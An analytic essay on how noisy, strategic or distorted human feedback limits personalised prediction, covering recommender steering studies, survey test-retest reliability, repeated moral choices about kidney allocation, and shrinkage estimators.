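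*Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (Li, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 34 active users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Many of them deliberately used clicks and viewing time to shape their feeds, for example by clicking on posts to get more of the same or quickly swiping past ones they disliked. Recommender systems usually treat this behaviour as unintentional feedback. The interviewees often wanted a more varied feed. If someone skips a cat video because she has seen twenty that day, a model that treats the skip as dislike will get her preferences wrong.

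Behaviour on a real platform is harder to study because researchers can't easily tell a strategic click from an honest one. The closest evidence comes from *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which reports a large randomised field experiment on a platform's campaign to promote social good. The campaign temporarily changed what users did, the recommender learned from that behaviour, and the platform remained more engaging after the campaign ended. These users were responding to the campaign, not trying to train the algorithm. But the recommender still carried their behaviour over into later recommendations, which it must do for deliberate steering to work. It remains unknown how many people deliberately steer their recommendations and whether they get better ones as a result.

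### A model of strategic viewers

Haupt and colleagues also modelled steering mathematically as a signalling game, in which one player knows something the other doesn't and can reveal it through actions that require some sacrifice. Here the viewer knows her tastes and signals them through what she watches.

The game starts with the service choosing a rule that turns viewing records into recommendations. A trial period follows, in which the service shows the viewer a mixture of content and she decides how often to watch each type. The service then applies its rule to what she watched and recommends one type of content from then on. The viewer gains 1 from watching an item she likes, loses 1 from watching an item she dislikes, and gets 0 from skipping. If she likes a share ℓ of some type of content and watches a share a of it, her average enjoyment per item shown during the trial is

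2 × min(ℓ, a) − a

This is highest when a = ℓ, meaning she watches exactly what she likes. She has a reason to watch differently only if it improves her later recommendations.

In the paper's main example, a majority and a minority of viewers both like 80 per cent of comedies. The majority also likes all football but no documentaries, while the minority likes 80 per cent of documentaries but no football. During the trial, each viewer sees one item on average, equally likely to be any of the three types. Later recommendations matter to viewers twice as much as the trial. The service recommends documentaries to anyone who watched a documentary or watched nothing, and football to everyone else.

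A minority viewer who watches only what she likes has an 18 per cent chance of ending up with football, because she may happen to watch a comedy and no documentary. She can remove this risk by skipping every comedy. She then loses 0.27 units of enjoyment during the trial but gains 0.29 afterwards, so she is slightly better off hiding her taste for comedy.

Haupt and colleagues conclude that minority viewers will also watch every documentary, including the ones they dislike, but this doesn't follow from their example. A viewer who skips all comedies is already certain to get documentaries. Exaggeration helps the viewer under a stricter rule that recommends documentaries only to people who have watched one. Under that rule, a viewer who watches all of them loses 0.07 units and gains 0.08. How viewers distort their behavior therefore depends on how the service treats missing evidence.

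In this model, the service and its viewers have the same interests, so steering doesn't require a conflict of interest. Haupt and colleagues prove that if the service assumes that viewing reflects true preferences and recommends at least two types of content, some viewers will distort their behaviour once they care enough about the future. They also show that, in a population with two groups, such distortion harms others in the same group. When most documentary fans exaggerate, the service comes to expect extreme behaviour from them and has more trouble recognising an honest fan.

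Viewers in the model know the service's rule, but real users have to guess it, and their guesses can be crude. In the TikTok survey, Haupt and colleagues asked which videos people would watch to be shown more sport. Most chose clips about beard-cutting and weight loss, and more than half explained their choices by what men and women typically watch. If people use stereotypes to influence what they are shown, their feedback will make them look more stereotypical than they are.

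### What exaggerated feedback still reveals

Deliberately distorted feedback can still contain a good deal of information. On a scale where 0 is neutral, a viewer's taste might be +1 for documentaries and −1 for football. If she doubles everything she reports, her feedback averages +2 and −2. The distortion b is as large as the preference itself, but the service still learns what she likes and dislikes.

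Exaggeration can even help when feedback is noisy. If the noise in a single response has a standard deviation of 1, an honest response has the right sign 84 per cent of the time, and a doubled one 98 per cent of the time. But the service would overestimate how much she would pay for a documentary channel. And if some people exaggerate more than others, the service can't tell from their feedback who cares most.

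Hiding a taste has more mixed effects. In the example with football and documentaries, skipping comedies raises the minority viewer's chance of getting documentaries from 82 to 100 per cent, but it leaves the service with no evidence that she likes comedies. One of Cen and colleagues' participants also gave misleading feedback in the music player, explaining that "sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm". The participant hated a song by the punk band Blink-182 but gave it a thumbs up in order to hear similar bands. Although this misrepresented their opinion of the song, it correctly indicated their interest in the genre.

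Some people do want to mislead the system. Another participant described liking things they disliked on YouTube, disliking things they liked, and trying to be "purposefully unpredictable" so that the site would not pigeonhole them. Such feedback may reveal almost nothing about a person's tastes. How it affects the choice between simple and detailed models depends on whether the same reversals recur, which a later section discusses.

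### Misreporting for other people

Users sometimes change their feedback to influence what others see. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, and 32 said they had interacted with content, or avoided it, for this reason. They may not have been trying to help others, but some organised campaigners do ask people to engage with work by marginalised creators that the campaigners believe the algorithm suppresses.

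Fedorova and colleagues show mathematically that such a campaign can benefit some users without harming any. Their model treats ratings as a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. The system finds patterns of users who like the same things, measures each pattern's strength by a number called its singular value, and drops the patterns below a threshold. Small groups with unusual tastes produce weak patterns, so the system may drop them and recommend popular items to those groups instead.

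In one example, 90 people rate a popular film 5 and a niche film 0, and four people do the reverse. The two patterns have strengths of about 47 and 10. If the threshold is 20, the system drops the second pattern and recommends the popular film to all 94. If 45 of the popular film's fans falsely rate the niche film 4.5, the strength of the second pattern rises to about 21, so the system keeps it. The four niche fans then get their film, and the 45 still get the popular one because they rated it higher. The total value of the recommendations, measured by true preferences, rises from 450 to 470.

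The campaign can fail if too many people take part. If all 90 fans of the popular film join in, the strength of the second pattern drops to about 7, because almost everyone who likes one film now appears to like the other. The system discards the pattern again, and the four niche fans are no better off than before. Fedorova and colleagues give conditions that guarantee success and a procedure for finding a suitable false rating, but the procedure requires information about other users' preferences that participants in a real campaign could only estimate. Their measure of welfare also counts only how much people like what the system recommends and ignores the effort of taking part, whereas Haupt and colleagues' model treats watching something you dislike as a loss to the user.

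They then simulated a campaign with data from Goodreads, a website where readers keep lists of books. They trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books, first on the real data of about 85,000 users and then on altered versions in which many readers of popular books had also added books by ten little-known authors. When a reader had actually chosen a book by Allan Stratton, one of the ten, the model recommended it 10 per cent of the time after training on the real data and at least 90 per cent of the time after training on the altered data. The other nine authors also gained, and the model's overall accuracy hardly fell.

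The test favors the campaign, however, because it assumes that 80 per cent of the users with a top-30 book among their choices take part, far more than a real movement could expect. The results for each author also come from only 10 to 26 readers. Fedorova and colleagues expect smaller campaigns to work too, but they did not test any.

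## How consistent is one person's feedback?

Even a viewer who isn't trying to impress anyone or train an algorithm may give a film four stars today and three next month. Researchers measure this noise by asking the same people the same question twice, which is called test-retest measurement. If the people who gave high ratings the first time give high ratings again, most of the variation in ratings comes from lasting differences between people.

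Reliability is the share of the variation in feedback that reflects these lasting differences. If preferences and persistent distortions are unrelated,

**reliability = (τ² + β²) / (τ² + β² + σ²)**

The correlation between two rounds of answers equals the reliability if each person's preference and distortion stay the same, and if the noise is equally large in both rounds and uncorrelated between them. If people remember their first answers and repeat them, the question looks more reliable than it is.

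The variance of the distortion, β², counts towards reliability because a retest can't distinguish a persistent distortion from taste. Highly reliable answers may therefore still be misleading.

Reliability also depends on who answers. If lasting differences between people have a variance of 0.6 and noise has a variance of 0.4, the reliability is 0.6. Among film students with similar tastes, the lasting differences might have a variance of only 0.2, which would lower the reliability to 0.33 even though each student is as consistent as anyone else.

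### The ceiling on prediction

Noise limits how well any model can predict a single response. Let s = θ + b be the stable part of a person's feedback. Because the noise is unrelated to s, the covariance between s and the response y is simply the variance of s. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives

corr(s, y) = √(τ² + β²) / √(τ² + β² + σ²) = √reliability

If reliability is 0.6, even a model that estimates s, the stable part of a person's responses, exactly will have a correlation of only √0.6, or about 0.77, with single responses. The person's own previous answer has a correlation of only 0.6 with the next one, because both answers contain noise. A good model can therefore predict someone's next answer better than their last answer does.

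The ceiling applies to the stable part of the feedback, which includes the distortion. Suppose 0.4 of the 0.6 comes from preferences and 0.2 from distortion. A model that predicts everyone's preferences perfectly but misses the distortion would correlate with responses at √0.4, or about 0.63, while one that also predicts the distortion would reach √0.6, or about 0.77.

### Missing opinions or vague questions?

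The longest-running debate about noisy answers concerns political surveys. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse analysed interviews in which the same Americans had answered the same policy questions up to three times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Converse concluded that many of the answers did not express attitudes at all, and that people who had never thought about an issue still gave an answer, often a different one two years later.

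Converse's main evidence was that the first interview predicted answers in the third about as well as the second did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the second interview should have predicted them better. He proposed that some people held firm opinions while the rest answered as if flipping a coin. If 65 per cent of people repeat their answer, this model implies that 30 per cent have a firm opinion, since half of the other 70 per cent will repeat theirs by luck. The model fitted almost perfectly for a question about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electrical power. Converse estimated that fewer than 20 per cent of the electorate had a real opinion on it. The fit was somewhat worse for the other questions.

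Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, attributed inconsistent answers to the survey questions. A person with a settled view may still waver between "agree" and "strongly agree", or read a vague question differently the second time. Achen estimated this measurement error and found that it accounted for nearly all the inconsistency in Converse's data. He also pointed out that Converse had to revise the wording for members of Congress, because the original questions were so simple that they were hard to answer.

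If the questions cause the inconsistency, averaging several of them should reveal stable opinions. In *The Strength of Issues*, Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) confirmed this by averaging many questions on the same broad subject, such as moral issues or government involvement in the economy. The averages became steadily more stable as they added questions, and could come close to being as stable as party identification, which hardly changes in most people. The averages also explained people's presidential votes much better than single questions did.

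Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) objected in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* that averaging removes random variation whatever its source. Someone who answered many questions by flipping a coin would also have a stable average, near the middle of the scale. They looked instead at who gives stable answers. If vague questions cause the noise, informed and uninformed people's answers should be about equally unstable.

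A survey interviewed 475 Americans in 1972 and again in 1976. The average correlation between their answers in the two years was 0.43 for a single economic question and 0.61 for a scale combining four such questions. Combining four equally noisy questions about exactly the same attitude would have given a correlation of about 0.75, so these four probably measured partly different things, and some people may have changed their minds. General political knowledge made only a modest difference to the scale's stability, but knowing where the candidates stood made a large one. The scale's correlation was 0.88 among people who correctly placed the two presidential candidates relative to each other on all four issues, and 0.36 among those who did so on none.

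Freeder and colleagues conclude that much of the instability is in the opinions themselves, and that only about 20 to 40 per cent of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. People who know the candidates' positions may also have more extreme views, which would raise the correlation without making anyone more consistent, but they report similar results with other measures of stability. Their evidence counts against the strong version of Achen's claim, but it is consistent with a good deal of measurement error, since averaging did raise the correlations.

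The ceiling on prediction is the same whichever side is right, but clearer wording can only help people who have an opinion to express.

### Noise or a change of mind?

Two answers from the same person can't show whether she changed her mind or answered inconsistently, as Zaller and Feldman (1992) note. With three or more rounds of answers, researchers can check whether the correlation between answers falls as the gap between rounds gets longer. Suppose a question has a reliability of 0.6 and true opinions correlate at 0.8 from one round to the next. Answers in neighbouring rounds will correlate at 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and answers two rounds apart at 0.6 × 0.8² = 0.384. If opinions never changed, both figures would be 0.6.

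In 1969 the sociologist David Heise published a way to recover reliability from such correlations. The two correlations between neighbouring rounds are multiplied together, then divided by the correlation between the first and third rounds, which here gives 0.48 × 0.48 / 0.384 = 0.6. The method assumes that reliability stays the same and that each change of opinion is unrelated to earlier ones. According to Zaller and Feldman, surveys with three and five rounds strongly suggest that almost all the instability in political answers is random.

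Real changes in preference are much easier to tell from noise in a group's feedback than in one person's. Someone who picks option A three times and then option B three times can seem to have changed her mind even if she is choosing at random. Six coin flips will show exactly one switch about 16 per cent of the time, and the same result all six times in another 3 per cent of cases. A model of one person is based only on her record, so it can easily treat chance as a change in preference.

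### Rating the same film twice

People are inconsistent even about films they have seen, which are often less remote from their lives than political questions. In *I Like It... I Like It Not*, Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009) had users rate the same films again. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) between the ratings ranged from 0.557 to 0.816 points, depending on the comparison. RMSE is the square root of the average squared difference, so it gives large differences extra weight.

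Both ratings in each pair contain noise, so the noise in one rating is smaller than the noise in their difference. If the noise in the two ratings is equally large and independent, dividing the standard deviation of the differences by √2 gives a standard deviation of 0.39 to 0.58 points for the noise in one rating.

Recommender researchers call the resulting limit the magic barrier. *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems*, which reports a user study on a commercial film site, defines it as the lowest error we can expect from any recommendation algorithm. If the noise in single ratings has a standard deviation of 0.5 stars, a model that predicts every viewer's stable rating exactly will still have an RMSE of 0.5 stars on new ratings.

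The barrier also hides much of the difference between good and bad models. If a model's estimates of the stable ratings are off by 0.6 stars, its measured error will be √(0.6² + 0.5²), or 0.78. Halving the real error to 0.3 stars lowers the measured error only to 0.58, a quarter less. Someone who didn't know the size of the noise might think the model could still improve a lot and add more detail to it. That detail could only fit the noise in the training ratings, because a measured error well below 0.5 on new ratings would suggest a mistake in the test or in the noise estimate.

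People's behaviour is noisy too, and music services can observe it repeatedly because people replay songs. Deezer treats listening to a song as positive feedback and skipping it, usually within the first 30 seconds, as negative, according to its paper *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025). A listener may skip a favourite song because she has just heard it or is trying to sleep, so a single skip is weak evidence of her general taste.

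### Who gets the kidney?

People may rate films and songs carelessly because the ratings matter little to them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) asked participants to make a more serious, though hypothetical, choice about which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants saw eight features of each patient, including the years of life the patient would gain, time on the waiting list and number of child dependents. Each session contained 60 choices, and sessions were about 45 hours apart on average. The analysis included 404 people who completed three to five sessions and passed the attention checks.

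Participants saw six pairs of patients twice in every session. The features and the two patients were in a new random order each time so that participants wouldn't recognise the pairs. The extended version of *Moral Change or Noise?* lists these pairs. In one, the first patient is obese and has no dependents, while the second has a normal weight and three dependents but has one alcoholic drink a day and two convictions for serious violent crimes. The patients are otherwise identical.

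Keswani and colleagues measured how often a person departed from her more frequent choice for each pair of patients. On average this happened 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. A person who saw a pair six times and chose at random would do so only about 34 per cent of the time, because chance alone usually leads her to choose one patient more often. The rate for the least stable pairs was therefore more than half of what guessing would produce.

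### Why close comparisons are the noisiest

Participants were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were evenly split. The Bradley-Terry model predicts this pattern. If two options have equal scores, a person asked to compare them twice will give different answers half the time. With a score difference of 1, the answers will differ 39 per cent of the time, and with a difference of 3, 9 per cent. In the comparisons used to train reward models, the noisiest labels should likewise be those for responses of similar quality.

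Keswani and colleagues estimated each person's score differences from her choices on the unrepeated pairs, and found more inconsistency where the difference was small. They take this as evidence that the inconsistency is more than random noise, since it depends on how hard the decision is. But noise that leaves preferences unchanged would produce the same result, because a small disturbance is more likely to reverse a close decision than a clear one. The estimate is also partly circular, since erratic answers shrink the fitted score differences.

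People also changed their own answers more often on the pairs that divided the participants. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) had already observed this link in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, which reports two smaller studies with 30 and 82 participants and up to ten sessions over two weeks. This is a problem for models of individual people, because each person's answers are least consistent on the questions where people differ most, and those are the questions where an individual model has most to add.

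Mistakes on close comparisons often do little harm. If a viewer is almost indifferent between two comedies, it hardly matters which one the service recommends. But in the kidney choices, a participant can be torn between two patients and still think the decision is very important.

### Shifts in the fitted model

People may also answer inconsistently because the way they decide has changed. To look for such changes, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's 60 choices in each session, then compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs of patients, correcting for chance agreement. Disagreement between a person's models, which they call "model instability", increased with the time between sessions. This is what we would expect if people's priorities drift, but the relationship was weak (a rank correlation of −0.12 between agreement and time).

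Noise alone would also make the models disagree. Each model estimates the importance of eight features from 60 choices, so a few careless choices will make the estimates differ somewhat from session to session, even if the person's priorities are fixed. People who answered the repeated pairs inconsistently tended to have unstable models (a correlation of 0.65). The researchers also report that, in the least stable group, the importance of the features shifted strongly as the sessions went on (r = 0.74). But their measure adds up the squared changes between sessions, so it can never fall, and it would rise even if a person's answers were pure noise.

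The models were clearly worse at predicting inconsistent people's choices. The researchers divided participants at the median on both measures and trained a separate neural network on each person's choices. These networks' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. A language model trained on everyone's choices showed a smaller gap of 5 points, though it made more errors than the individual networks in all groups. No model could have closed the gap entirely, because if someone departs from their usual choice between two options a fifth of the time, a model can predict that choice correctly at most 80 per cent of the time.

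The best evidence that preferences really changed is that, in three of the four comparisons for the least stable group, models trained on one session generally did worse the further ahead they had to predict. Constant noise would make the predictions equally bad however far ahead the models predicted. But participants may have become more careless as the study went on, which would also raise the error.

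Even a real change can be hard to interpret. People who gave consistent answers to the repeated pairs came to rely on fewer features over the sessions. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may have grown tired and taken a shortcut, or that practice may have helped them work out what mattered to them. A model should give more weight to their early choices if they were tired, but to their later choices if they were learning. The choices fit both explanations, so the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons.

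## When does an average predict a person better than a model of that person?

The average of a viewer's own feedback includes her noise and distortion, while a population average leaves out what is particular to her taste. Which average is closer to her true preference depends on which of these errors is smaller.

### The break-even point

Suppose a service wants to know how much each viewer enjoys documentaries, measured in stars. As before, τ² and β² are the variances of taste and distortion between viewers, m is the average distortion, and σ² is the variance of the noise in one rating. This noise includes how well the particular film happened to suit the viewer. Assume for now that distortion is unrelated to taste, so that on average documentary fans inflate their ratings as much as everyone else does.

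If a viewer has rated n documentaries, her personal average equals her preference plus her distortion plus whatever noise remains after averaging. Its mean squared error, taken over all viewers, is

**personal average: β² + m² + σ²/n**

The average over a large population keeps only the shared distortion, so it misses a viewer's preference by m plus the distance between her taste and the typical viewer's. Its mean squared error is

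**population average: τ² + m²**

The shared distortion harms both methods equally. If everybody inflates documentaries by half a star, both errors rise by 0.25. The personal average is therefore better only if

**β² + σ²/n < τ²**

Suppose there is no distortion, preferences have a standard deviation of half a star (τ² = 0.25), and the noise in one rating has a standard deviation of one star (σ² = 1). The population average then has a mean squared error of 0.25. The personal average has a mean squared error of 1 after one rating, 0.25 after four, and 0.0625 after 16, so it predicts better only once the person has given more than four ratings.

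With distortion, the two averages tie at n = σ²/(τ² − β²). The viewer needs about 7 ratings to reach the tie if β² is 0.1, 20 if it is 0.2, and 100 if it is 0.24. Once β² reaches 0.25, the personal average never overtakes the population average, however many films she rates. This would happen if viewers liked documentaries about equally but differed a lot in how cultured they wanted to look.

These errors are averages over viewers, and the population average can be badly wrong for a particular viewer. If her taste lies 1.5 stars from the mean, the population average has a squared error of 2.25 for her. It also gives everyone the same prediction, so it can't identify the viewers who like documentaries most. Personal averages can do this to some extent, even when distortion gives them a higher squared error than the population average.

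Averaging over similar viewers is a compromise between averaging over everyone and modelling each viewer separately. If age and country account for 40 per cent of the variance in taste, the average within each group leaves only a variance of 0.15 unexplained. Without distortion, a viewer then needs about 7 ratings before her own average predicts her better than the group's, compared with 4 to beat the average of all viewers. But members of a group can share a distortion, as supporters of the same party do in political surveys, and averaging their ratings doesn't remove it.

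### The price of detail

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, use a standard formula that splits a model's prediction error into three parts:

**total error = bias² + variance + noise**

Bias is the gap between the truth and a method's average estimate over many samples of data. Variance measures how much the estimate changes from one sample to the next. The population average is strongly biased for a viewer with unusual tastes but has almost no variance. Without distortion, the personal average has no bias and a variance of σ²/n, but a persistent distortion adds bias.

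A more flexible model can have less bias and still predict worse. Gigerenzer and Brighton invented a yearly temperature pattern that followed a cubic curve, then fitted other curves to samples of 30 noisy observations. A quadratic curve, though too simple to match the pattern, predicted it better than a tenth-degree polynomial, which could have matched it exactly but was also flexible enough to fit the noise.

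The same thing happens when a service replaces a personal average with a detailed personal model, such as one with separate weights for a film's length, age and language. If least squares estimates p such parameters from n ratings, noise adds about pσ²/n to the error of the fitted preferences. With ten parameters and the numbers above, the tie moves from 4 ratings to about 40 for films like those she has already rated, or to about 51 if new films have random, normally distributed features.

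The comparison assumes that viewers still differ by 0.25 on average from a model that gives everyone the same ten weights. If the ten weights capture larger differences in taste, say 0.5, the number of ratings at which the two methods tie falls to about 20. Adding detail to a model is therefore worthwhile when the detail describes something on which people differ a lot.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared regression, which estimates a weight for each predictor, with a simpler rule that puts all predictors on the same scale and weights them equally. In one case, both methods predicted the grades of 90 psychology students from ten measures, such as test scores and ratings by other students. The equal-weight predictions had a correlation of 0.60 with the grades, against 0.57 for regression tested on students it had not been fitted to. For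 faculty ratings of 111 students, predicted from three measures, the correlations were 0.48 for equal weights and 0.38 for regression.

Regression was better than equal weights at telling neurosis from psychosis in a study of 861 psychiatric patients, with a correlation of 0.46 against 0.34. That study had about 78 patients for each of its 11 predictors, compared with nine students per predictor in the study of grades. Dawes cites simulations in which regression needed 15 or 20 observations per predictor to beat equal weights.

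Equal weights do well because predictions change little when the weights are somewhat wrong, which Dawes calls a "flat maximum". If two predictors are unrelated, a score that counts the first double and a score that counts the second double still have a correlation of 0.80. The formula for the tie similarly implies that if regression needs 15 to 20 observations per predictor to match equal weights, using equal weights instead of the best ones adds only about 5 to 7 per cent of the noise variance to the squared prediction error.

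However, equal weighting requires someone to know whether each predictor raises or lowers the outcome. This is easy with students, because better earlier grades rarely predict worse performance. It is harder with tastes, because a film's length may attract one viewer and put off another. Dawes's results therefore support giving everyone the same simple model only where people agree on which features are good and which are bad.

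### Simple rules against regression

Gigerenzer and Brighton point out that Dawes's comparison was slightly unfair, because only regression was tested on new data. They describe a later study by Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein that tested both methods on new data in 20 data sets. Each task was to say which of two things ranked higher, such as which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Regression fitted the known cases better, but equal weighting, which they call tallying, was on average more accurate for new cases.

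Take-the-best, an even simpler rule, did better still. It ranks the predictors by how often each one alone gives the right answer, then chooses between the two options using the first predictor that distinguishes them. It used an average of 2.4 predictors per decision, while tallying and regression used 7.7.

Gigerenzer and Brighton conclude that ignoring information can improve predictions even when gathering and processing it takes no effort. They attribute the success of the take-the-best heuristic to its low variance, which it has because it doesn't estimate how the predictors depend on each other. In their account, which method predicts better depends on the problem and the amount of data, and one method can be better in small samples and another in large ones.

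The strongest objection to this conclusion is that regression and simple rules are two ends of a scale, and a method between them may predict better than either. Similarly, an estimate between a person's own average and the population average may predict better than either average alone.

### Shrinkage

Instead of choosing between a viewer's own average and the population's, a service can combine them:

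**estimate = population average + w × (personal average − population average)**

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. Without distortion, the mean squared error of this estimate is w²σ²/n + (1 − w)²τ². It is smallest when

**w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)**

The weight w is the reliability of the personal average. Using this weight is called shrinkage because it pulls each person's estimate towards the group average, and pulls it further when that person's data are less reliable. The resulting error is (1 − w)τ².

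With the earlier numbers, the population average and the viewer's personal average both have an error of 0.25 after four ratings. Shrinkage weights them equally and has an error of 0.125. It improves less on the better of the two averages when their errors differ. After one rating, it gives the personal average a weight of 0.2 and has an error of 0.2, compared with 0.25 for the population average. After 16 ratings, that weight is 0.8 and the error is 0.05, compared with 0.0625 for the personal average.

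Shrinkage can at most halve the error of the better method in this calculation, so a service that chooses well between the two averages already gets most of the benefit. *Minimax Estimation for Personalized Federated Learning* (2021) proves a similar result for federated learning, in which many devices train models without sharing their raw data. Either a single averaged model or separate local models will come within a constant factor of the best possible worst-case error, depending on how much the users differ and how much data each has.

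Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tested shrinkage on 18 baseball players. They used each player's batting average after his first 45 times at bat in the 1970 season to predict his average for the rest of the season. On a scale that makes the noise about equal for all players, these predictions had a total squared error of 17.56. Shrinkage, which put a weight of only 0.209 on each player's own record and the rest on the average of all 18 players, reduced the error to 5.01.

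Most of this improvement came from the group average. Their table of results implies that predicting the same average for all 18 players would have given an error of about 5.66. Using each player's own record over 45 attempts reduced the error further, but by much less than using the group average did.

James and Stein proved in 1961 that, for three or more quantities measured with normal noise of known size, a form of shrinkage has a lower expected total squared error than using each quantity's own average, whatever the true values are. But predictions for some individuals can be worse even when the total error is lower. Shrinkage gave worse predictions for three of the 18 players, including Roberto Clemente, an exceptional hitter. He hit .400 in his first 45 attempts, and shrinkage cut the prediction to .290, but he hit .346 over the rest of the season. Efron and Morris calculate that,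 in the worst case, shrinkage could give a player in a group of this size an expected squared error 4.6 times as large as using his own average would.

Shrinking estimates toward the average would be a problem for a viewer whose tastes are rare. Efron and Morris suggest limiting how far the method can move anyone's estimate. One version of the limit lowered the maximum expected error from 4.6 to 1.52 times that of the player's own batting average, while keeping 80 per cent of the expected reduction in error. It also raised Clemente's prediction to .351, but the total error for the 18 players was somewhat larger than under ordinary shrinkage.

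Bekci, Jasin and Uichanco (2026) applied the same idea to shopping in *Borrowing Strength Across Stores*, using data from several hundred shops of a European clothing chain. They fitted a model of customers' choices that extends the Bradley-Terry model to more than two options. One version used only a single shop's sales, another used the same model for all shops, and a third shrank each shop's model towards the others. They then ranked products by predicted revenue and measured how much of the actual revenue came from the top-ranked products.

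On average, this share was 2.6 percentage points higher with shrinkage than with separate models, and 3.1 points higher than with the common model. Shrinkage did better than each of the other two in more than 80 per cent of the comparisons. The separate models and the common model performed about equally well on average, so the retailer would have gained little by choosing between them for the whole chain. However, each shop's data combines many customers, and data on one person will usually be much scarcer.

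### Is it ever best to ignore information?

*Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) used the same reasoning to respond to the case for simple rules. A Bayesian model starts from a prior, an assumption about the likely weights before it sees any data. The paper proved that such models become tallying or take-the-best as the prior grows infinitely strong. Data then can't change how the tallying model weights the predictors, or make the take-the-best model account for how they overlap. At the other extreme, a model with no prior behaves like ordinary regression.

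Parpart and colleagues tested models along this scale on the 20 data sets from the earlier study. Models with a prior of intermediate strength, which used all the information but gave it less weight than regression did, performed best in all 20. The simple rules had beaten regression because regression had no prior. More data also helped ordinary regression. When predicting which of two houses had sold for more, it did worse than take-the-best after training on 20 comparisons but better after training on 100.

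Even regression beat tallying when both were given each predictor's direction in advance, meaning whether it should count for or against an option. Parpart and colleagues explain that regression had lost earlier because it could get these directions wrong. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) describes another intermediate method, which pulls regression weights towards those of a simple rule instead of towards zero.

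This is a good answer to the claim that ignoring information is best, but it depends on choosing the strength of the prior well. Parpart and colleagues plotted accuracy for many strengths and showed that it peaked at an intermediate one. Someone making real predictions has to choose the strength beforehand, usually by testing which one best predicts data held back from training. This works for house prices because the held-back data contain actual sale prices. With preferences, the held-back data are more feedback from the same people, who may distort it in the same way.

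### Scoring on distorted feedback

Suppose now that distortion varies between viewers slightly more than taste does, with β² = 0.3 and τ² = 0.25. There is no shared distortion (m = 0), σ² is still 1, and each viewer has rated 20 documentaries. The personal average has an error of 0.3 + 1/20 = 0.35, so the population average, with an error of 0.25, is better.

The service can't see true preferences, so it tests both methods on new ratings, whose systematic part is θ + b. The personal average already includes the viewer's distortion, so it misses this target only by the remaining noise, 0.05. The population average misses it by τ² + β², or 0.55. The personal average therefore appears 11 times better, even though it is worse at predicting what people like. Noise in the new ratings adds 1 to both errors, bringing them to 1.05 and 1.55, so the personal average still appears better, but by a smaller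 ratio.

Shrinkage can solve the problem if the service knows how much of the variation is distortion. The best weight is then

**w = τ² / (τ² + β² + σ²/n)**

which is 0.25/0.6, or 0.42, and the error falls to 0.146. The viewer's ratings still contain useful information about her taste even though her personal average does worse than the population's.

But a service that tunes the weight using feedback will count distortion as taste and set the weight to (τ² + β²)/(τ² + β² + σ²/n), or 0.92. The error will then be 0.296, which is higher than if the service ignored her ratings altogether.

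| Method | Weight on the person's own average | Error against true preferences | Error against the systematic part of new feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal average | 1 | 0.350 | 0.050 |
| Shrinkage tuned on feedback | 0.92 | 0.296 | 0.046 |
| Correct shrinkage | 0.42 | 0.146 | 0.196 |
| Population average | 0 | 0.250 | 0.550 |

When m = 0, the error of shrinkage tuned on feedback, measured against true preferences, is τ² + w(β² − τ²). This method beats the population average if and only if distortion varies less than taste. When distortion varies more, collecting more ratings increases the error because w rises. In the example, the error grows from 0.268 with one rating per viewer towards 0.3 as the number of ratings increases. Meanwhile, the error measured on new feedback falls, so the model would appear to be improving.

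A closely related problem occurs in recommender systems. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) notes that a test set drawn at random from biased data is also biased, which can make any model that has captured the bias look better than it is. If a service has mostly shown popular films, for example, the test data will contain mostly popular films too. One remedy is to collect test data by showing people random items, but this is expensive.

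*Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results* (2020) used simulated users, whose true preferences the researchers knew. One of its measures was recall, the share of the items a user likes that a recommender finds. When the test data were a uniform sample of what users liked, measured recall was correct on average. When the data favoured popular items, measured recall was too high. These studies concern which items appear in the data, while the example above concerns what people say about them, but in both cases the test data have the same fault as the training data.

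Dawes gives an example in which measurement may have made a model look more accurate. He predicted how happy couples were by subtracting how often they argued from how often they made love. Among 27 people at the University of Oregon, the result correlated at 0.40 with their self-rated happiness. A study of 28 couples in Texas found a correlation of 0.81. The Texas participants had rated their happiness after recording their arguments and lovemaking, not before, which Dawes suggests may explain the higher correlation. One of them decided to divorce after noticing how much the couple fought.

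This is only suggestive, because the samples are so small and the studies may differ in other ways. But if Dawes is right, keeping the record changed how people judged their relationships and brought their ratings closer to the formula. The higher correlation would then be weak evidence of how well the formula predicts the happiness of couples who don't keep such records.

Possible distortion in the feedback also weakens the reply to Gigerenzer and Brighton. Parpart and colleagues are right that some intermediate model will do at least as well as the simple rule, but the service has to find that model, and testing on distorted feedback leads it to give too much weight to the individual. If β² is larger than τ², the plain average beats the model the service would choose.

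### When distortion depends on taste

So far we have assumed that distortion is unrelated to taste, but the two are often related. When people exaggerate, their feedback moves further from the average the stronger their tastes are, while hiding an unpopular taste moves feedback towards the average.

This doesn't change the error of either average, only how much a service could learn from the viewer's ratings if it interpreted them correctly. The personal average is still off by her own distortion and the remaining noise, and the population average is still off by the shared distortion and her distance from the typical taste. The two averages therefore still tie at the same point for given values of β², m and τ².

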